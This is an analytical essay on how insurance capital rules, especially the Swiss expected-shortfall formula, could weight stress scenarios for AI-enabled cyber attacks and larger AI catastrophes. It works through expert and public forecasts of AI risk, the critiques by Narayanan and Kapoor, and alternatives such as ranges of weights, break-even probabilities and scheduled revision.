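Cyber attackers respond to defences, as terrorists do, and the four steps do not allow for this. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year on one software company, each with a 2% chance of success, for an average of 0.2 successes a year. The company then improves its defences, and the chance falls to 0.4%. If the attackers carried on as before, the average would fall to 0.04. If they instead moved eight of their ten attempts to a similar company without the new defences, the average across both companies would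 be 0.168. An insurer that assumed no reaction would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about four.

Defenders adapt too, and they can use many of the same models. In July 2026 the Bank of England set up a forum where financial firms and officials share information about AI threats and ways to use AI in defence. It is hard to say which side will gain more in any given year, and past attacks are a poor guide because neither side had these tools.

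### Weights that go out of date

A single annual weight works for earthquakes, but the risk from AI could be very different in December than in January. If the central weight of 0.18% were the correct annual rate at the start of the year and the rate then doubled every four months, it would average about 0.6% over the year, and the ES would be about 720 instead of 404. The doubling time is illustrative, and the frequency of attacks need not grow as fast as the models improve.

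An insurer that set its weight in January 2026 would have missed a noticeable change in the outlook over the following months. On 1 April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had yet to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this could change quickly. Later that month, after Anthropic launched its Mythos model, the Bank's governor said that the company may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. By July the Bank had given frontier AI more prominence in its report on financial stability, which UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, interpreted as a message that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

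Updating the weight more often would help only if there were new evidence to base the updates on. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), British financial firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years. These counts are available quickly, but most of the incidents are far smaller than the one in the scenario, and the counts do not show how many depended on AI. The total could therefore double without any change in the risk of a catastrophic attack, or stay flat while that risk grows.

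### Failures that reach many firms together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. One weakness in a widely used AI model or software product can cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day and also harm the firms that are supposed to share those losses.

The Swiss formula assumes that the scenario does not affect the insurer's other results. This assumption has a limited effect in this example. With a weight of 0.18% and a loss of 1,000, the formula gives an ES of 404, and the ES cannot exceed 447 however closely the scenario and the other losses are connected.

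Connections inside the scenario matter more because they increase the loss itself. In the British test, no reinsurer accounted for more than 10% of the insurers' losses before reinsurance from any one event. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same group, and it was unclear how much cover would be left if several of those companies had losses at once. If the example insurer received only half the reinsurance it expected, its loss would be about 2,230 and its ES about 625.

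The same weakness could also cause more than one attack in a year, but the Swiss formula allows only one scenario a year. For example, a model that helps one criminal group compromise a software company could help another do the same a month later. If half of the years with an attack had two attacks, each costing 1,000, the central ES would be about 490.

Trading is another possible connection. The Bank of England is examining whether AI agents that react alike could deepen a fall in share prices. Cloud services are a more familiar connection. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent Microsoft and Google outages as a reason not to depend on a single provider of critical software. If an AI-enabled attack also set off a market fall, the assumed investment loss of 50 would be much too small.

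Insurers that use the same model can also make the same mistake about the risk. CyberCube reports that 75% of the 40 largest cyber insurers use its analytics. Shared models make insurers' figures easier to compare, which the British supervisor wanted. But if a widely used model underestimates the frequency of attacks through trusted software, many insurers will hold too little capital for the same event, and they will all discover the error when it happens.

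## Does weighting settle the dispute over AI probabilities or move it?

The weight in the AI example came mostly from judgment, and estimates for larger AI catastrophes vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates of the probability that AI wipes out humanity or causes a comparable disaster, informally called p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20%, but added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

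A probability such as 20% also needs a time period before anyone can use it as a scenario weight. If it covers 50 years and the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.45% a year, and with a loss of 1,000 the example insurer's expected shortfall (ES) is 607. If it covers the next ten years, it is 2.2% a year and the ES is 1,087.

### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against using these numbers in public policy. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers can point to past accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur. For human extinction through AI, there are no similar events and no reliable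 theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment. A good track record might still earn trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill in forecasting elections or wars carries over to such a different event.

Their objection is partly political. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and must therefore be able to explain the probabilities it acts on. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

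A prescribed scenario weight falls between these cases, because private firms use it but a public body imposes it. Requiring an insurer to hold more capital is much milder than forbidding a company to release an AI model, so it arguably needs less justification, although the insurer's shareholders and customers still pay for the extra capital.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) applies the same objection to cost-benefit analysis. It argues that the effects of a policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that restricting access to AI might even make a catastrophe more likely. It favors policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the underlying assumptions turn out to be wrong. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same pair, accepts that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted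 but demands a stronger justification for them, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists.

In *Radical Uncertainty*, Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay make a broader objection. They consider it misguided to attach subjective probabilities to all possible future events, because this produces "spurious precision". In a policy brief with the same title, Kay (2020) complains that modern finance treats risk and uncertainty as the same thing, though an older usage distinguished them.

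Their example is Covid-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but they didn't know enough to give a probability for a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. That event is extremely specific, though, so the example provides little evidence about whether a broad class of pandemics can be given a weight.

NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of the book, describes the alternative as choosing strategies that are robust to different futures. For an insurer, this would amount to an ordinary stress test, and someone would still have to choose how severe the scenarios are. R-bloggers' *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* (2026) grants that a good probability model is often unavailable but questions the replacement, a "reference narrative", which the reviewer takes to mean essentially acting as though one story will happen.

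### Probabilities implied by decisions

The usual Bayesian reply is that refusing to state a probability does not avoid using one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual probability p of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected saving is

p × 0.5 × $1,000 billion

which exceeds the cost if p is above 0.2%. A government that compares only expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if p were below 0.2%.

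A government may have other reasons, such as doubt that the measure works or dislike of the restriction on freedom, and then its decision alone is weak evidence about p. Capital rules leave less room for this, because any sum added for a given loss corresponds to some weight, as with the Swiss add-ons. Leaving out a scenario that the model also omits corresponds to a weight of zero.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked how, if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, the two could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk. He supported policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also help if it is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends stated probabilities, because other people can check over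 time who forecasts AI progress accurately.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI companies. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. Under British nuclear rules, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but usually doesn't say how much. Koessler and colleagues want this choice made openly and regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make it.

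They are nevertheless closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than this suggests, because they consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They mainly propose using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger further safeguards. Under the Swiss formula, by contrast, the capital figure follows mechanically once a supervisor has set a weight.

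### What happens to each judgment

Merging scenarios with a model involves at least six judgments, and none of them disappears:

| Judgment | Effect of the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Choice of scenario | transfers it to the supervisor, if the scenario is prescribed |
| Width of the event class | adds it |
| Loss | exposes it, but leaves it with the firm |
| Weight | adds it to the stress test and usually transfers it to the supervisor |
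| Dependence | hides it under the Swiss formula, exposes it in a causal network |
| Tail level | leaves it in the law, but gives it a new effect |

A public list of scenarios at least lets critics see what the supervisor has left out. If the list includes an AI-enabled cyber attack but no AI-enabled epidemic, they can object to the omission, whereas they would have trouble finding the same gap in an internal model.

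An ordinary stress test needs neither a weight nor an event class, but once the scenario is weighted, someone must choose both. Even so, a stated weight of 0.1% is easier to criticise than the probability implied by a purely statistical model. Every loss distribution gives extreme losses some probability, often as a by-product of a bell curve that nobody chose with an AI catastrophe in mind.

Dependence gets no such scrutiny under the Swiss formula, which has no number for it that a supervisor could change. Rebonato's networks show the connections but require estimating more probabilities.

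The tail level reflects how much safety society wants, which evidence about AI cannot settle. Once scenarios have weights, it also determines which disagreements matter. Suppose one expert assigns a weight of 0.2% to a loss of 1,000 and another assigns 2%. At the Swiss tail level of 1%, the ES is 419 for the first and 1,080 for the second. At 0.1%, the figures would be 1,080 and 1,206. The disagreement matters much less under the stricter standard because the insurer must hold the full loss on either view.

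### What a common weight achieves

The division of labour is the most attractive feature of these hybrids. An insurer knows its policies and customers much better than its supervisor does, but it has no special knowledge of how often AI will cause a disaster, and it has a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and that a subjective process makes this easy. A common weight prevents insurers from understating the probability. It would also have removed the firms' disagreement about probabilities in the British cyber test.

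Insurers are then tempted to understate the loss instead. With a weight of 0.2%, a loss of 1,000 adds 153 to the example insurer's ES. If the insurer persuades its supervisor that the loss would be only 500, the addition falls to 53, whereas halving the weight would reduce it only to 76. A supervisor can at least check the loss estimate against policy wordings and customer records.

Firms that use a common weight also share any error in it, as users of shared cyber models do. Critics may not notice the error, because other estimates tend to move toward a published number. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen with published forecasts of AI risk, which later forecasters may use as a starting point and adjust only slightly. A supervisor that then surveyed experts could be reassured that they agreed with its weight, even though their agreement reflected no new evidence.

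### Estimates above and below the tail level

How much the choice of weight matters depends on whether plausible estimates lie above or below the tail level. Recent estimates come from a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up to collect monthly forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his view that forecasting AI milestones is useful but forecasting extinction is not.

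The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for two kinds of disaster. The larger is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the smaller is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The next table converts the median forecasts into annual probabilities, assuming a constant risk from mid-2026. The last column assumes that either event would cause the example insurer a loss of 1,000, so that only the probability differs.

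| Event and forecasters | Forecast | Per year | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.02% | 280 |
| Larger, experts, rapid AI progress | 1% by 2030 | 0.22% | 434 |
| Smaller, general public | 35% by 2050 | 1.7% | 1,068 |
| Smaller, experts | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% | 1,125 |
| Smaller, superforecasters | 70% by 2050 | 4.8% | 1,138 |

For the smaller event, the public's and the superforecasters' forecasts differ by a factor of almost three, but the capital differs by only 7%. For the larger event, the expert forecasts differ by a factor of about 12 depending on the speed of AI progress, and so does the addition to capital, which ranges from 14 to 167.

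The results at the bottom of the table are less stable than they look. A disaster with 50 deaths somewhere in the world would cost most insurers very little, so the weight for a loss of 1,000 at a particular insurer must be much lower than 4%. In the AI example, the corresponding steps reduced the weight to 0.18%, which is well below the tail level, and at weights that low the dispute matters again.

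MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports higher estimates for severe outcomes. Its panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years. That is at least 2.1% a year for each risk, about twice the Swiss tail level. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or more. The risks surely overlap, but 85% is so far above the 1% that the other panel gave the larger event by 2030 that the two panels were probably thinking of different kinds of catastrophe. A supervisor who took a weight from either panel would have to start with that panel's definition of catastrophe.

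### The record of AI forecasts

The best long-run test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 other experts forecast and debated in several stages between June and October. Their estimates still differed widely at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

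By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, none of them about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability they assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
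| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, which advanced more slowly than they expected. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, although the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a supervisor could not use it to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

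Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and because a common scoring rule penalizes underestimating a rare event's probability far more than overestimating it. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress, but a forecaster can make that error and still overestimate how dangerous AI is.

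Speed is still central to the dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then overcome limits that those two treat as lasting. Someone who accepts this would want a weight that can rise very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records cannot reveal exaggerated fears of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher. A supervisor should care about this error because a forecaster who never goes below 1% would give every scenario with a loss of 1,000 an ES of at least 1,000, including those with a true probability of 0.01%, for which 274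 is enough.

But the calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If the events all had true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. 100 scenarios would provide that many in ten years. Such a test might expose forecasters who exaggerate rare risks in general, but it would not show that the others understand AI.

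### Ranges instead of single weights

If no single weight is defensible, a supervisor could publish a range. For the AI attack, an insurer's board learns more from a range of 0.04% to 0.8% than from the central figure of 0.18%. But the legal requirement must be one figure, so someone still has to choose a point in the range.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, a few high values dominate the average and make it misleading. This is right if the aim is to describe where most of the estimates lie, but the high values should count when setting capital. If a weight is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the insurer has a 0.505% chance of facing the event, which is the ordinary average and about five times the geometric mean.

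In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts how strong their evidence is, as well as for a probability. "Belief" measures the evidence that an event will happen, and "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence that it won't. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. A probability based only on the sides you have seen would be 1/3.

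The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe as C ÷ (C + N), where C is the evidence for it and N is the evidence against it. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives 25%, and so does an expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, who has almost no evidence either way. In one study, a sceptical group estimated the probability at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know.

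These measures would help a supervisor see what experts disagree about, but they hardly narrow down the capital figure. If the nearly ignorant expert were describing the next 12 months, Belief would be 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%. For a loss of 1,000, the expected shortfall is 343 when weighted by Belief and 1,266 when weighted by Plausibility. Lohn concedes that these measures too "quantify the unknowable", and cautions that they are not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

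### Break-even probabilities

Sometimes a decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, recommended setting decision thresholds first, arguing that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions. In capital rules, the threshold is the weight on a stress scenario at which an insurer no longer has enough capital.

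Suppose the example insurer has 600 available. With a loss of 1,000, the requirement reaches 600 at a weight of 0.44%, or about once in 230 years. The supervisor then has to judge only whether the AI attack is more or less likely than that. The range of estimates, 0.04% to 0.8%, includes 0.44%, so the dispute still matters. If the insurer had 900, the requirement would reach that amount at a weight of about 0.85%, and everyone whose estimate falls within the range could agree that the insurer had enough.

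The same approach works for choices about cover. If the insurer stopped insuring customers of the vulnerable software product, it would avoid the loss of 1,000 but give up 2 a year in profit. On expected losses alone, dropping the cover is worthwhile if the weight is above 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. But the scenario also ties up capital. If capital costs 6% a year, each 0.1% of weight costs the insurer about 4.6 a year in capital and 1 in expected losses. Counting both, the break-even weight falls to about 0.036%. This is just below the bottom of the range, so the insurer would drop the cover at any weight within it.

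Break-even probabilities are probably the most useful of these remedies, because they show when people can disagree about AI and still make the same decision. They are harder to calculate for public policy, where the cost of a restriction and the value of what it prevents may be as disputed as the probability.

### Scheduled revision

Supervisors could also review weights at fixed dates, using updated forecasts and the outcomes of earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel has begun to answer earlier questions again, and more questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030.

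New evidence may change minds only slowly, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither group moved much towards the other. The institute looked for questions whose answers might narrow the gap, but one of the best short-term questions was expected to narrow it by about one point.

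A supervisor could instead announce in advance which observations would change the weight, borrowing the idea of capability thresholds. It might give an AI attack a weight of 0.1% and raise it to 0.6% once a model passes a specified test. Insurers would know what to expect, but with a loss of 1,000 the example insurer's ES would jump from 343 to 718, and its competitors would need new capital at the same time. Phasing in the increase would make the capital easier to raise, but insurers would be short of capital while the supervisor already considered the risk higher.

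### Losses that capital cannot cover

Even a perfectly accurate weight would not ensure that an insurer could pay every loss. With a weight of 0.01% on a loss of 100,000, the example insurer's ES is 1,264, which would cover only 1.3% of that loss. To make the insurer hold the full amount, the supervisor would have to increase the weight to the 1% tail level, and an insurer whose ordinary losses are in the hundreds could never raise 100,000.

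The insurer's owners can lose no more than they have invested. Policyholders or taxpayers bear the rest, so with capital of 1,264 the owners are no worse off after a loss of 100,000 than after one of 2,000. Capital gives them a reason to prevent losses the firm could survive, but much less reason to care how far a loss that ruins the firm exceeds its resources.

The insurer also holds its capital in assets such as shares and bonds. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would presumably destroy much of their value and disrupt the courts and banks that an insurer needs to settle claims. Money cannot compensate the dead in the way it can replace a factory or lost income, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay.

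Capital rules for insurers also affect AI developers only indirectly. A higher weight might raise a developer's premiums, and an insurer might offer a discount for better safeguards. But the insurer can instead exclude the risk, as in the software product example. The insurer's capital requirement then falls, but the attack remains just as likely and its former customers bear the loss.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would target them more directly, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it can be hard to prove what caused a loss and that liability may discourage useful development. Liability, like capital, depends on someone being able to pay. They favor resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the biosecurity forecasts, screening and safeguards on AI models removed most of the risk that AI had added,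 whereas holding capital against the same epidemic would not make it less likely.
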